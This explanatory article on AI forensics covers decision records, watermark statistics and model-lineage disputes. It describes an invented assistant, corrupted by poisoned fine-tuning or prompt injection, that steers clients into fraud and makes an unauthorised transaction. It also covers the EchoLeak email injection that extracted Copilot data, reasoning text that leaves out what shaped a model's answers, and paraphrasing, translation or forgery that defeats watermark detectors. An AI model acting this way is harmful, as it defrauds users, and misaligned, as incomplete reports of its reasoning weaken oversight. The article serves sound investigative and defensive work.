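# Watermarks and decision records as forensic evidence in AI incidents

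## What an investigation of an AI incident has to establish

AI forensics is the investigation of an AI system after it has played a part in some harm, such as a fraud or a data breach. It grew out of digital forensics, the practice of recovering evidence from computers in a form that will survive a challenge in court. It also deals with material rarely found on a seized laptop, such as the billions of numbers (the weights) that make up a trained model. Two kinds of evidence concern the AI system itself. Watermarks and fingerprints link an output, a model or an agent to its source. An agent is a model that a surrounding program allows to act, for instance by running commands or placing orders. Decision records let an investigator reconstruct the agent's steps.

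*AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) follows one invented case through every stage of an investigation. A regulated financial advisory firm deploys an AI assistant built by another company. The assistant works from a system prompt (its standing instructions), a store of documents it can search, and the history of its dealings with customers. It can also execute transactions, subject to policy checks. Over several weeks it begins to steer clients toward a fraudulent product, and eventually triggers a transaction that nobody authorised.

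Several explanations fit. Someone may have planted bad examples in the fine-tuning data, which is used late in training to adapt a model to its job. Someone may have corrupted an entry in the document store, or hidden instructions in material the assistant read so that it followed them as if they came from its user (a prompt injection). The provider may have updated the model, or the permission layer around the transaction tool may have been weak. Dehghantanha and Homayoun also keep open the possibility that there was no attacker and the model caused harm while working as built.

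An investigator has five separate things to find out:

1. Which model acted? The contract names one, but the provider may have changed it since, or somebody may have substituted another.
2. Whose operation was it? The provider makes or hosts the model, and the operator runs it for a purpose. Here the operator is plainly the advisory firm. After an attack by strangers, this can be the hardest thing to learn.
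3. What happened, and in what order? This covers the weeks of bad advice as well as the transaction.
4. What caused it?
5. Who is answerable?

Attribution, a finding that a particular model, operator or person was behind an act, deals with only the first two. Even a sound attribution may not settle the rest. For example, proof that the provider's model wrote the bad advice would not rule out any of the explanations above.

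An incident can also have several causes. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, treat an incident as a chain of system factors (training, the system prompt, the code around the model), contextual factors (the task, the tools, the information within reach) and cognitive errors (visible failures in noticing, understanding, deciding or acting). They use the last term without assuming that an agent thinks like a person. In the adviser case, a corrupted document would be a contextual factor, the lack of any filter for it a system factor, and the assistant's obedience to it a cognitive error. All three could be present at once, so who is answerable depends partly on which of them each party could have prevented.

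People can disagree about when an incident began. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) points out that the OECD's definition of an AI incident requires actual harm, while the AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases, also accepts near harm. A firm that dates an incident from an unauthorised transaction, for example, may not think to save the records from the weeks before it.

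### How a model writes and an agent acts

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words coded as integers. It computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next, written $p(x_t \mid x_{<t})$, where $x_t$ is the next token and $x_{<t}$ is all the tokens before it. The software draws one token from that distribution, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the model produces an end marker or the text reaches a length limit. *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs*, a 2024 paper, describes this process and a text watermark that acts on the draw. The draw is also one reason the same question can get different answers. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours likely tokens, and at zero the software always takes the most probable one. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*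 reports that commercial services still give varying results at temperature zero, although in theory the output should be repeatable.

An agent puts this process inside a loop. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop in Codex, OpenAI's software agent. The surrounding program assembles a prompt from instructions, a list of available tools and the user's request, and sends it to the model. The model returns either a final answer or a tool call, which is a request to run a command, fetch a page or use another program. The program, not the model, runs any command on the user's machine. It then appends the result to the prompt and queries the model again, perhaps hundreds of times before the model returns a final answer. Everything has to fit in the context window, the maximum number of tokens for one query. When a conversation grows too long, Codex replaces it with a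 shorter stand-in, part of which is encrypted. An investigator who has the whole conversation therefore may not have the prompt the model received at a later step.

### What the marks and records can answer

An output watermark is a hidden statistical signal in generated text, images or other output that someone with the secret key can detect. It can help establish which model acted, or more precisely, whose marked system produced the output. The adviser's messages to clients could carry a watermark, but the transaction probably could not, because an order contains little more than an account, a product and an amount.

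Two other kinds of evidence concern the model itself. A model watermark is a signal that a developer places in the weights or behaviour so that copies can be recognised later. A model fingerprint is a measurable trait that nobody planted, which an examiner compares across two models to test whether they are related. Either could help show that the model behind the adviser was a substitute, or a copy of somebody else's. Xu, Yue and colleagues (2025) report in *Copyright Protection for Large Language Models* that "fingerprint" once covered only unplanted traits, but they follow newer usage and apply it to planted marks as well. Readers of an expert report have to check which meaning is intended, because a planted mark raises questions about who planted it and when.

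An agent watermark is a signal carried by an agent's choice of actions or tools instead of its wording. *AgentMark* (Huang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the need for one with a sentence about a user who bookmarks and tags a travel post. The platform receives only the two actions, without the words that could have carried a text watermark. AgentMark hides an identifier several bits long in the agent's successive choices. If a provider gave each customer a different identifier, the watermark could be evidence of whose operation it was as well as which agent acted.

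These marks reveal little about the sequence or cause of an incident. To establish those, an investigator needs decision lineage, the linked record of instructions, inputs, model versions, tool calls and approvals that led to an action. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) calls for a record that, even after a task has passed through five agents, shows why each agent acted, which source, model, memory, permission and tool it used, who approved the action, and what changed as a result. *PROV-AGENT* (2025) gives an example from 3D printing, in which one query traces a surprising decision about layer 2 to the tool that produced it and retrieves the exact prompt and response. Another query traces the decision to the original sensor data. The approvals and permissions in such a record also help establish who is answerable, which no watermark can settle.

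### Three investigators, one incident

How much of this anyone can use depends on what they can reach. Dehghantanha and Homayoun distinguish three levels of access:

- White-box access covers the model's internals and history: weights, training data, fine-tuning data and the process that produced them.
- Grey-box access covers the deployment, meaning logs, prompts, the document store and records of tool calls, without the weights or training data.
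- Black-box access covers only inputs, outputs, timing and other behaviour visible from outside.

They treat these as rough shorthand, since a real investigator may have the weights but not the training data, or logs but not the system prompt.

In the adviser case, the provider has white-box access and traces the steering back to poisoned fine-tuning examples, a finding that Dehghantanha and Homayoun grade as high confidence. The firm, with grey-box access, correlates prompts, documents, tool calls and policy logs. It finds with medium confidence that the suspicious document does not reproduce the behaviour on its own and that the policy checks ran as configured. A regulator who starts with only the reported outputs builds a surrogate, a model that imitates the assistant's behaviour. The regulator can then show, with low confidence, that the harmful advice was systematic, but can't tell whether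 the fault lay in the model or in what it was given to read.

The grades belong to an invented case, and Dehghantanha and Homayoun warn that the provider's techniques are often approximate in large models and should count as indicators, not automatic proof. The provider also has a conflict of interest, because only it can test the fine-tuning data and it may have to answer for that data. The firm's finding does not clear the firm either, because if every policy check ran as configured and an unauthorised transaction still went through, the configuration itself needs explaining.

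Ezell and colleagues examined EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot through which a malicious email could extract confidential data. Researchers reported the flaw and Microsoft fixed it. Working from public advisories, Ezell and colleagues could infer that Copilot's safeguards had missed both the malicious input and the harmful output. They could not determine whether the model had mistaken the instructions hidden in the email for a user's request, or had recognized them as malicious and complied anyway. They wanted the activity logs, the system documentation and the model's reasoning text, which it writes before it answers or acts. But even reasoning text is limited as evidence of cause. Gruber and Hilgert (2026) note in *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems* that providers of leading models now often release only summaries of this text, and that models frequently leave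 out cues that shaped their answers.

### What disappears first

Investigators of ordinary computers collect the most perishable evidence first. Dehghantanha and Homayoun propose an equivalent order for AI systems, from the quickest to vanish to the most durable:

1. The working memory of the chips running the model, which the next request may overwrite.
2. The assembled context window, meaning the full text the model received. Unless someone logged it, it usually goes when the request ends.
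3. Network traffic and tool calls in transit, which an investigator can recover only if a capture was already running.
4. The ordinary memory of the host computer, including the state of the agent program.
5. Logs of requests, responses and routing, if anyone switched logging on.
6. The document store, which changes as people add and remove material.
7. Saved records of the agent's actions, and its accumulated memory.
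8. The model's weights and saved training checkpoints.
9. The training data and the history of how the model came to be.

The long-lived evidence at the bottom of the list is often the best for explaining a cause, but the provider usually holds it. The evidence at the top is lost to everyone unless somebody arranged beforehand to record it.

Gruber and Hilgert installed OpenClaw, a popular open-source personal assistant, on a virtual computer and compared disk images from before and after each of a series of actions. The most informative record was the transcript, the stored sequence of the agent's messages, reasoning text, tool calls and tool results. After a user deleted a session, its transcript stayed on disk under a changed name. OpenClaw did not store the assembled context window, and its clean-up routine deleted runtime logs more than 24 hours old, so the early logs of a fraud that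 built up over weeks would be gone. Providers keep records longer, though not indefinitely. Ezell and colleagues reported that in 2025 Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and for up to two years where it had detected a policy violation. It had agreements with some approved customers to store nothing by default.

Noticing an incident late makes these problems worse. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents.

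Surviving evidence needs a chain of custody, a documented history of who held it and whether it changed. For a fixed file, such as a set of model weights, the long-established method is to compute a hash, a short code that changes if the file changes, and record every transfer. A hash taken after the incident doesn't show whether that file was running at the time. A document store or an agent's memory keeps changing, so the examiner can only save a copy at a known time. Tamper-evident logs, which expose later changes to their entries, partly address this problem. In the adviser case, the regulator saves transcripts and the version names reported with them, then learns that the provider has already updated the model. Dehghantanha and Homayoun call the missing safeguard model version attestation, a verifiable, timestamped link between a piece of behaviour and the exact model, settings and documents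 that produced it.

Investigators can replay an episode by running it again, often with one element removed, to see whether the outcome changes. Even a complete record would not guarantee a successful replay. Gruber and Hilgert held constant everything they could and still got different traces. The same request for a reminder sometimes resulted in a scheduled job and sometimes in an edit to a file of periodic tasks. They attributed this to random token sampling, small differences in the assembled context, and outside services that respond differently each time. One replay that fails to reproduce the harm is therefore weak evidence that the removed element caused it.

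### Where the field began and what it lacks

Baggili and Behzadan (2019) gave the first working definition of AI forensics in *Founding The Domain of AI Forensics*. They defined it as the tools, techniques and protocols for extracting, collecting, analysing and reporting digital evidence about failures in AI-enabled systems. They wanted investigators to establish the sequence of events, where the failure took place, whether malice was involved, who was responsible, and whether anyone could have prevented it. They had doubts about watermarks as proof that a model is authentic, since people might tamper with or forge them, and thought software hashes could be more reliable.

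In *FALC*, Staeves, Jaisinghani and colleagues (2026) object that a definition built on failures leaves out AI systems that work properly but are used to commit crimes. They catalogue the traces an AI system leaves from planning to use, match these traces with the questions an investigator might ask, and rate each pairing by whether established techniques suffice, need adapting or are lacking. They tested the catalogue on one real investigation, of an Uber self-driving test car, and they concede that the ratings involve judgement.

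They think established techniques can already show what actions an AI system performed and whether someone replaced the model during deployment. They see a need for new techniques to determine whether a model is stolen, what its intended purpose is, how training data shaped it, and how its actions link to what a user typed. Gruber and Hilgert found that a transcript often lets an examiner follow the chain from a user's request through the reasoning text to a tool call. That finding is compatible with the need for new techniques if following the chain means establishing the order of events. Showing that the request caused the action is harder, particularly when the reasoning text may leave out what mattered.

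The entry on training data applies to the adviser case, where the investigation's strongest conclusion was the provider's finding, made with high confidence, that poisoned fine-tuning examples caused the assistant to steer clients toward the fraud. Staeves and colleagues know of no forensic technique that can reliably predict what a given set of training data will do to a model, so by their assessment this conclusion depends on a method that is still unproven as evidence.

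## What Gemini's text watermark can prove

In May 2024 Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, began watermarking the text its Gemini chatbot gives users. The watermark, SynthID-Text, is part of the SynthID family, which also covers images, video and audio. Google DeepMind (2024) warned at the launch that SynthID was not a complete solution for identifying AI-generated content.

An investigator with only the text of a fraudulent email could in principle use the watermark to test whether Gemini produced it. How much a positive result proves depends on the statistics behind the test, which are easiest to follow in an older, simpler watermark.

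### The green-list test

Kirchenbauer and colleagues' *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023) describes a scheme that acts before the model picks each token. The software combines a secret key with the preceding text to seed a random number generator, which splits the vocabulary into a green list, holding a fraction $\gamma$ of all tokens, and a red list, holding the rest. The software then adds a fixed amount $\delta$ to the model's raw score for every green token. This multiplies the odds of a green token against a red one by $e^{\delta}$, so green tokens appear more often, but a red token can still be picked when its raw score is much higher. The split changes with the context, so a token that is green in one sentence may be red in the next.

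Anyone with the key can recreate the splits and count the green tokens. In unmarked text each token has a chance $\gamma$ of being green by coincidence. If a text of $T$ tokens contains $g$ green ones, the test statistic is

$$z = \frac{g - \gamma T}{\sqrt{\gamma(1-\gamma)T}}$$

which expresses the surplus of green tokens in standard deviations, the usual measure of random variation.

Suppose $\gamma = 0.25$ and the text has 200 tokens, or roughly 150 English words. An unmarked text would have about 50 green tokens, give or take 6. If the examiner counts 80, $z = 4.9$. On the usual bell-curve approximation, the p-value is about 5 in 10 million, which is the chance that an unmarked text would score at least that high. A text of 20 tokens with 8 green ones has the same 40% green share, but $z$ is only 1.5, and about 6% of unmarked texts would score at least that high.

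The bell curve is less accurate in its far tail. *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (2024) treats the green count as a binomial variable, like the number of heads in a series of biased coin tosses. Calculated exactly with this method, the chance of 80 or more green tokens in 200 is about 22 in 10 million, over four times the bell-curve figure. The chance of 8 or more in 20 is about 10%. Both methods also assume that the tokens are independent. A text that keeps repeating a phrase can count one coincidence several times, so an examiner should discount the repeats before quoting a figure.

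### Why a small p-value is not enough

A p-value is the chance of seeing the score if the text is unmarked. An investigator wants the chance that the text is marked, given the score. Lawyers call confusing the two the prosecutor's fallacy. To calculate the second from the first, the investigator also needs to know how common marked texts were among those tested and how often the detector catches them.

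If a platform runs the test on 10 million unmarked texts and flags everything that scores 4.9 or more, it should expect about five false alarms, or 22 on the exact count. If its archive also holds five marked texts and the detector flags all of them, at best half of the flagged texts are really marked.

Commercial detectors can be much less strict than this. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*, reports that OpenAI's detector catches about 80% of watermarked 200-token passages at a target false-positive rate of 1%. Suppose a firm runs a detector with those rates on 10,000 staff emails, of which 50 are watermarked. It would catch about 40 of them and wrongly flag about 100 others, so less than 30% of the flagged emails would be watermarked. A flag on a single ransom note would be far more likely to be correct if investigators already knew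 that the suspect was using the model.

### How SynthID-Text marks a text

SynthID-Text replaces the green list with a tournament between possible next tokens. *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* sets out the steps:

1. The software hashes the last four tokens together with the secret key. The result is a seed.
2. From the seed, several scoring functions $g_1, \dots, g_m$ each assign a 0 or a 1 to every token in the vocabulary, in a pattern that looks random without the key.
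3. The software draws $2^m$ candidates from the model's own probability distribution. With three scoring functions there are eight candidates, and a likely token may appear among them several times.
4. The candidates meet in pairs. The one with the higher score under $g_1$ goes through, with ties broken at random. The winners meet under $g_2$, and so on until one token is left. That token goes into the text.

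DeepMind's experiments mostly used 30 tournament rounds. Playing out every match would require more than a billion candidates per token, but software can calculate the outcome without drawing them all. On a small model from Google's open Gemma family, the tournament added 0.57% to the time needed to generate each token.

With two entrants per match, the tournament leaves the model's average word choice unchanged. In a single round, a token $x$ with probability $p(x)$ wins with probability

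$$p(x)\,\bigl[1 + g(x) - \bar g\bigr]$$

where $\bar g$ is the average score of all tokens, weighted by their probabilities. Say the model is describing a fund's performance and gives "well" a probability of 0.6 and "strongly" 0.4. If only "well" scores 1, its chance rises to 0.84. If only "strongly" scores 1, the chance of "well" falls to 0.36. If the two tie, which happens half the time, it stays at 0.6. The average over all these cases is again 0.6. A reader sees nothing odd, but someone with the key can work out which way each draw leaned. A stronger setting puts more than two entrants in each match, at some cost to the quality of the text.

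To test a text, the detector recomputes the seeds and averages the scores of the tokens that actually appear:

$$\text{Score}(x) = \frac{1}{mT}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{\ell=1}^{m} g_\ell(x_t, r_t)$$

Here $r_t$ is the seed at position $t$. Unmarked text scores about 0.5, and marked text scores higher. The detector needs the key but not the model. It can abstain when a score falls in the middle, which lowers the error rate on the texts it does classify.

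DeepMind tested the watermark on live Gemini traffic by sending a random share of queries to a watermarked model and an equal number to an unwatermarked one, then comparing the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings on about 20 million responses. The thumbs-up rate was 0.01% higher with the watermark and the thumbs-down rate was 0.02% lower, but neither difference was statistically significant. In a smaller test, raters compared pairs of answers to 3,000 questions and showed no significant preference.

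This is strong evidence that Google could mark text at scale without users noticing a drop in quality, but it doesn't show how often the detector errs. The main detection tests used smaller open models that answered questions from a public dataset. An expert witness couldn't get an error rate for Gemini emails from either the quality evidence or these tests.

### Commands, code and structured data

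The tournament can only choose among tokens that the model could have generated. The amount of choice is called entropy, which is high when the model spreads its probability over many tokens and low when it puts nearly all of it on one.

In a one-round tournament, the expected score of the winning token is $0.5 + 0.25(1 - \sum p^2)$, where the sum runs over the probabilities of all the candidates. With two tokens at 60% and 40%, the expected score is 0.62. At 99% and 1% it is 0.505, barely above the 0.5 of unmarked text. Random variation in the average score shrinks only with the square root of the text's length, so an examiner would need nearly 600 times as much text in the 99% case to reach the same confidence. If the model is certain of the next token or runs at temperature zero, the tournament has only one token to choose from and leaves no mark. *BiMark* (2025) explains that, for the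 green-list test, the p-value reflects the false-positive rate, while the rate of missed marks depends on entropy.

Much of the evidence in a security case is text of this kind. A command has to name a real file and a valid option, and a payment order has fixed field names and an exact amount. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) says that Claude models use a version of SynthID-Text with Anthropic's own key, and that code generally carries less of the mark than other writing. Comments in the code can carry it because the model can choose their wording freely. An agent that broke into a network might therefore leave thousands of commands with almost no watermark to test, along with a ransom note long enough to give a clear result.

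Designers can force a mark into constrained text, but doing so lowers the text's quality. *Semantic Differentiation for Tackling Challenges in Watermarking Low-Entropy Constrained Generation Outputs* (2026) compared its own method with one that marks machine translations. The other method achieved near-perfect detection but lowered a standard measure of translation quality by about 6% and produced some awkward word choices. A wrong token in a command is more serious than an awkward word in a translation, because it may stop the command from working. The problem may get worse as AI advances, since DeepMind notes that larger and more advanced models tend to concentrate probability on fewer next tokens.

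### Who can run the detector

Google watermarks more text than its documentation makes clear. In a 2026 thread on its developer forum, *Does Gemini API text output carry SynthID watermarking?*, a small game company asked about text from the API, the service through which other companies' programs use Gemini. A Google representative answered that this text carried no watermark and that Google had no plans to add one. The same person later corrected this, saying that API text does carry the watermark, as does text from AI Studio and Antigravity, two of Google's tools for developers. Customers then asked when the watermarking had begun and whether structured output affected it. Google replied that it doesn't publish activation dates for each model, and did not answer the question about structured output. An examiner with an API text from 2025 may therefore be unable to tell whether it should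 carry the watermark.

Outsiders cannot check text for Gemini's watermark. Kohli (2026), in *We're making it easier to identify AI-generated content globally*, announced in October that anyone could use Google's SynthID Detector website. Rijo (2026), in *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies*, lists the 20 file formats the site accepts, all for images, video or audio. Google told customers on its forum that no public or self-service tool checks text from its hosted Gemini models. DeepMind published its text-watermarking code in 2024, but the open-source detector only works for people who run their own model with their own keys. Google Cloud is developing a detection service for text but has given no release date.

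For Gemini text, the police would have to ask Google to run the test, and a defence expert could not repeat it without Google's help. Google might also have an interest in the result, for example if a victim blamed Gemini for the harm. *VOW* (2026) proposes tying a positive result to a key the provider has committed to, which would at least let outsiders check that Google had not switched keys.

Other providers have opened their text detectors a little further. According to Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, regulators, law enforcement, journalists and independent researchers can apply to use a private preview. OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* says that access to its detector starts with researchers. The EU's code of practice on marking AI content allows such restrictions for text, as Verfassungsblog (2026) notes, though its default for other media is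 free public access. One security argument for limiting access is that a public detector also helps people who want to defeat the mark. Still, Byrne (2026) reported in *Despite the EU AI Act’s watermarking rule, AI firms struggle to recognise* that Scott Aaronson, a former OpenAI researcher who proposed an early watermark of this family in 2022, was "disappointed" by the lack of effective detection tools for the public.

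### Editing, translation and forgery

Text often changes before an investigator sees it. People may rewrite it to hide its origin, but they also shorten, translate and polish text for ordinary reasons. OpenAI's detection rate falls from about 80% to 17% after a quarter of the words change. *Watermark under Fire*, a 2025 evaluation by Liang and colleagues, found that SynthID-Text detection fell from 99.8% on unaltered text to 49.8% after moderate paraphrasing and 23.2% after translation.

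Tamim and Khan (2026), in *AI Watermark Evidence Fails Forensic Readiness*, cite those results and report worse ones of their own. They tested the green-list scheme, a variant with one fixed green list, and an open-source version of SynthID-Text, with 30 marked texts for each. Before any editing, the detectors missed 70%, 83% and 80% of the marked texts respectively. Paraphrasing removed the mark in every run where the detector had first found one from either green-list scheme, and in 58 of 59 runs for SynthID-Text. The SynthID-Text detector also flagged 10 of 184 paraphrased human texts, or 5.4%, as watermarked.

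These figures are weaker evidence about Gemini than the title suggests. The texts were only 50 tokens long. With $\gamma = 0.25$, a green-list detector set at $z = 4$ would need 25 green tokens out of 50, twice the number expected by chance, so a high miss rate is unsurprising. For SynthID, Tamim and Khan counted a score above about 0.53 as a positive, but unmarked text averages around 0.5, and random variation in a short text can easily be as large as that difference. They acknowledge that they did not test Google's production system, which may use other settings.

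In one study, moving the SynthID threshold by 10% changed 93.6% of the verdicts. Across these studies, the detection rate for unaltered text ranges from 17% to 99.8%, depending on the watermark, the length of the text, the model and the threshold. An error rate measured in one setting therefore can't be applied to a disputed email written in another.

Some newer designs survive editing better. *DualGuard* (2025) had an AUC above 0.95 after synonym replacement, rephrasing and translation, where AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen marked text outscores a randomly chosen unmarked one. But *VOW* cautions that a high AUC does not guarantee useful detection when the false-positive rate has to be very low, as it would in a criminal case.

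In a study of text marking, the European Commission (2026) found that no single method met all its requirements, and that the robust ones are open to forgery because third parties can edit a text without removing the mark. Someone could add a threat or a false statement to a marked text, and the detector would still flag it. The DeepMind researchers list forgery as a known weakness of watermarks like theirs. DualGuard's designers built their watermark to detect and trace forged marks, and report that it does both much better than the green-list scheme.

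The p-value compares the score with what chance would produce in unmarked text. A score of 4.9 is therefore good evidence against coincidence, but it doesn't make it any less likely that someone forged the watermark to make Gemini look responsible.

### From a marked text to a person

Suppose Google does find its mark in a phishing email. An investigator might want to draw four conclusions, each of which needs more evidence than the one before:

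- **The text carries the mark.** The detector's result supports this, provided that the examiner fixed the threshold beforehand and knows the error rate for texts of this length and type.
- **Gemini wrote it.** The investigator also has to consider forgery, later editing, and another model that picked up the mark by training on Gemini's output. Even a genuine mark is ambiguous. Anthropic says of its own version that a positive result cannot separate text Claude wrote from text Claude heavily edited, and that a translation by Claude carries the mark throughout. If Gemini behaves the same way, a letter that a person wrote in Polish and had translated into English would test positive.
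- **A particular user requested it.** The published SynthID-Text design has no place for a user's identity. The investigator needs account records, or a stored copy of the conversation that matches the email.
- **That user did the harm.** The person who asked for the text may not have sent it. A security trainer could have requested a sample phishing email that somebody else stole and used. Mail logs, payments or seized devices would have to make the connection.

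A user-specific mark would help with the third conclusion, and SynthID's image watermark already has the capacity for one. *Explaining SynthID* (Rijo, 2026) describes a version for outside partners that hides a 136-bit message in an image, enough to distinguish one customer or deployment from another. The decoder looks for the mark and reads the message separately, so a damaged image can still be recognisable as marked but no longer traceable to a customer.

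Text has less room for an account number. A provider would need 30 bits to give each of a billion accounts a different number, and would have to recover those bits from word choices that may barely be enough to show whether the text is watermarked. *WorldCup Sampling for Multi-bit LLM Watermarking* (2026) presents a text watermark that carries a message, and tests it after deletion, translation, rephrasing and mixing with unmarked text.

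A provider could instead give each customer a separate key, a setting close to that of *Watermarking Language Models for Many Adaptive Users* (2024). But checking a text against many keys makes a false match more likely. If Google checked one email against a million customers' keys, with a false-positive rate of 5 in 10 million for each, the chance of matching at least one innocent customer would be about 39%. Google could set a stricter threshold, but then it would need longer texts.

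Even a perfect user-specific mark would identify only an account, not the person using it. Criminals use stolen accounts, and one business account may serve thousands of people. In the corrupted financial adviser case, such a mark in the messages would lead to the advisory firm, which everyone already knew was the operator. User-specific marks would also let a provider link anonymous writing to its customers, including those who had done nothing wrong. Anthropic says its text watermark contains nothing that could identify a user or an organisation.

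### When the detector finds nothing

A detector may find no watermark in AI-generated text for several reasons. The passage may be too short, consist of code, or have been edited. The model may have produced it before its provider began watermarking. The EU gave providers until 2 December 2026 to make older models comply, according to Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026). Anthropic warns that Claude Sonnet 4.6 may not mark text reliably when a customer changes the default temperature. OpenAI's API customers choose whether to have a watermark, and people who run an open model on their own machines can leave it out.

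OpenAI's figures suggest that a negative result can be weak evidence if the text may have been edited. Suppose investigators think it equally likely that an OpenAI model that watermarks its output did or did not produce a 200-token message. If nobody has edited the message, a negative result lowers the probability that the model produced it from 50% to about 17%. If a quarter of the words may have changed since, the probability falls only to about 46%.

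## Disputes over which model another was built from

When there is no watermarked text to test, the model itself may be evidence. Police might find a set of weights on a seized server, or a company might suspect that the model behind a hostile agent is its own under a new name. Many developers publish their models' weights, and anyone can then fine-tune a model on new data, prune it (remove parts to make it smaller) or merge it with another. Public libraries such as Hugging Face now offer hundreds of thousands of models, according to *Spectral Signatures of Large Language Models* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026). An investigator who can identify a model's ancestor learns which weaknesses it may have inherited and which developer might be able to help.

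Much of the public argument about how to tell which model another was built from has come from accusations of plagiarism. One accusation in 2024 ended in an apology within a week, while another in 2025 was flatly denied.

### Llama3-V and the bamboo slips

On 29 May 2024 a small team that included two Stanford undergraduates, Aksh Garg and Siddharth Sharma, announced Llama3-V, a model that handles images as well as text. Other developers soon noticed that it resembled MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5, an open model from Tsinghua University and the Chinese company ModelBest. Both models were built on Llama 3, an open language model from Meta, so they would have had some similarities even without copying. But Yicai Global's *Stanford AI Team Says Sorry for Plagiarizing LLM Code* reported that the two also had the same structure and configuration file.

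The most telling evidence was that Llama3-V could read the Tsinghua Bamboo Slips, ancient texts written on strips of bamboo, and made the same mistakes as the Chinese team's model. The team had trained its model to read the slips. Liu Zhiyuan, a member of the team, said in Shine's *Stanford AI team apologizes for plagiarizing Chinese university's model* that they had scanned and annotated the slips word by word and never published the data.

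Shared mistakes are better evidence of copying than shared correct answers, because even unrelated models agree when both are right. If each difficult character had five equally plausible misreadings, two unrelated models that misread the same ten characters would make the same ten errors about once in 10 million cases. In practice, some misreadings are more likely than others because some characters look alike, so the true odds would be less extreme.

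Outsiders then tried to reproduce the copying and, according to a post on BestHub, found that Llama3-V ran without modification on MiniCPM's code and that a very slightly altered copy of MiniCPM behaved almost exactly like Llama3-V. The first result shows only that the two models had the same architecture, which a team can copy without taking any weights. The second is stronger evidence that the weights were copied, although comparing the models' weights number by number would have been a more direct test.

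Garg and Sharma apologised and withdrew the model. Pandaily's *Stanford AI Project Authors Apologize for Plagiarizing Chinese Large Model* quotes their reply, in which they took full responsibility but said they had mainly helped a third member, Mustafa Aljadery, promote Llama3-V and had not known of the Chinese work. ScheerPost's *Stanford University Team Issues Apology Over Allegations of Copying Chinese Project* (2024) reports that they also said Aljadery had written the code and that they had since lost contact with him. They admitted that the architecture was "very similar" and that they had failed to check its originality, but this was not an admission that anyone had copied weights. The bamboo slips pointed to the model's source but could not show which of the three people had used that source.

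Another weakness of the test was that only the Chinese team held the private data, so everyone else had to trust that it had never leaked. Zhang (2025), in *Matrix-Driven Instant Review*, counts the case as a success for secret test questions but objects that outsiders can rarely run such tests, because only the developer knows the questions. Zhang describes the texts as oracle-bone inscriptions, whereas Liu and the press called them bamboo slips.

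### Secret trigger questions

Before releasing a model, a developer can train it to give particular answers to questions that nobody would normally ask. If a suspect model gives the same answers, it was probably built from the marked one. These question-and-answer pairs serve as a model watermark, which an examiner can check for through an ordinary chat service, without seeing any weights.

Some developers might prefer questions in plain language, which look less suspicious in training data. Suppose there are ten of them, and an unrelated model would give each secret answer with probability 0.01. The chance that it gives four or more is

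$$\sum_{k=4}^{10}\binom{10}{k}(0.01)^k(0.99)^{10-k}\approx 2\times10^{-6}$$

or about 2 in a million. Four matches out of ten would therefore be strong evidence, even though the suspect failed most of the test.

The calculation assumes that the ten answers are independent, so an unrelated model that gives one secret answer is no more likely to give another. This assumption fails if all ten questions follow one pattern, or if somebody has posted the list online and the suspect model's developer has unknowingly trained on it. In the extreme case, where an unrelated model gives either all ten answers or none, the chance of four or more is 1%, about 5,000 times the chance the formula gives.

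The 0.01 figure also needs supporting evidence. If the true figure is 0.05, the chance of four or more matches rises to about 1 in 1,000. To be reasonably sure that it is no higher than 0.01, an examiner would need about 300 answers from unrelated models with no matches. Using random strings as the secret answers largely avoids this problem. Zhang gives the example of a six-digit hexadecimal code, which a blind guess would get right about once in 17 million attempts, although a leaked list would defeat that test too.

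Published success rates for planted marks are hard to compare because the same name can refer to different measures. *KinGuard* (2026) tests its own method against older ones and reports a "fingerprint success rate" for each. For the older methods, this is how often a trigger produces the fixed answer. KinGuard's method trains the model on a set of related texts and later tests how it continues them, and its rate is based on AUC, the statistic used earlier for text watermarks. An expert who quotes such a rate in court would have to explain what it measures.

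### Huawei's Pangu and Alibaba's Qwen

Developers who put no watermark in their model can still compare its weights with those of a suspected copy. On 30 June 2025 the Chinese technology company Huawei released the 72 billion weights of its model Pangu Pro MoE. MoE stands for "mixture of experts", a design that divides part of a model into many sections and uses only a few of them for each token. Four days later a group calling itself HonestAGI accused Huawei of having "upcycled" Qwen-2.5 14B, an open model from its competitor Alibaba, instead of training Pangu Pro MoE from scratch. Upcycling means turning an ordinary model into a mixture of experts and then continuing to train it.

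The test in Yoon, Chun and colleagues (2025), *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs*, is simple enough to run with a few lines of code. Each layer of a language model has four attention matrices, called query, key, value and output, which control how the model combines information from different tokens. For each matrix $M$ in layer $l$, the examiner calculates the standard deviation $\sigma_l^M$ of all its weights. This gives four curves that run from the first layer to the last. After rescaling each curve to the same average and spread, the examiner correlates it with the corresponding curve from the other model:

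$$\rho^M=\operatorname{corr}(\hat{\mathbf S}_A^M,\hat{\mathbf S}_B^M)$$

where $\hat{\mathbf S}_A^M$ is the rescaled curve for model $A$. A result of 1 means that the curves have exactly the same shape. If one model has fewer layers, its curve is stretched to fit.

For Pangu and Qwen, the correlations were 0.867 for the query matrices, 0.928 for key, 0.939 for value and 0.973 for output, an average of 0.927. Most other pairs among the twelve models had correlations between 0.3 and 0.7. Yoon and colleagues also checked models known to be derived from others. Nvidia's fine-tuned version of Llama 3.1 had almost the same curves as the original, and Alibaba's own upcycled model was close to the ordinary model it came from. The feed-forward layers, another part of the network, also matched between Pangu and Qwen.

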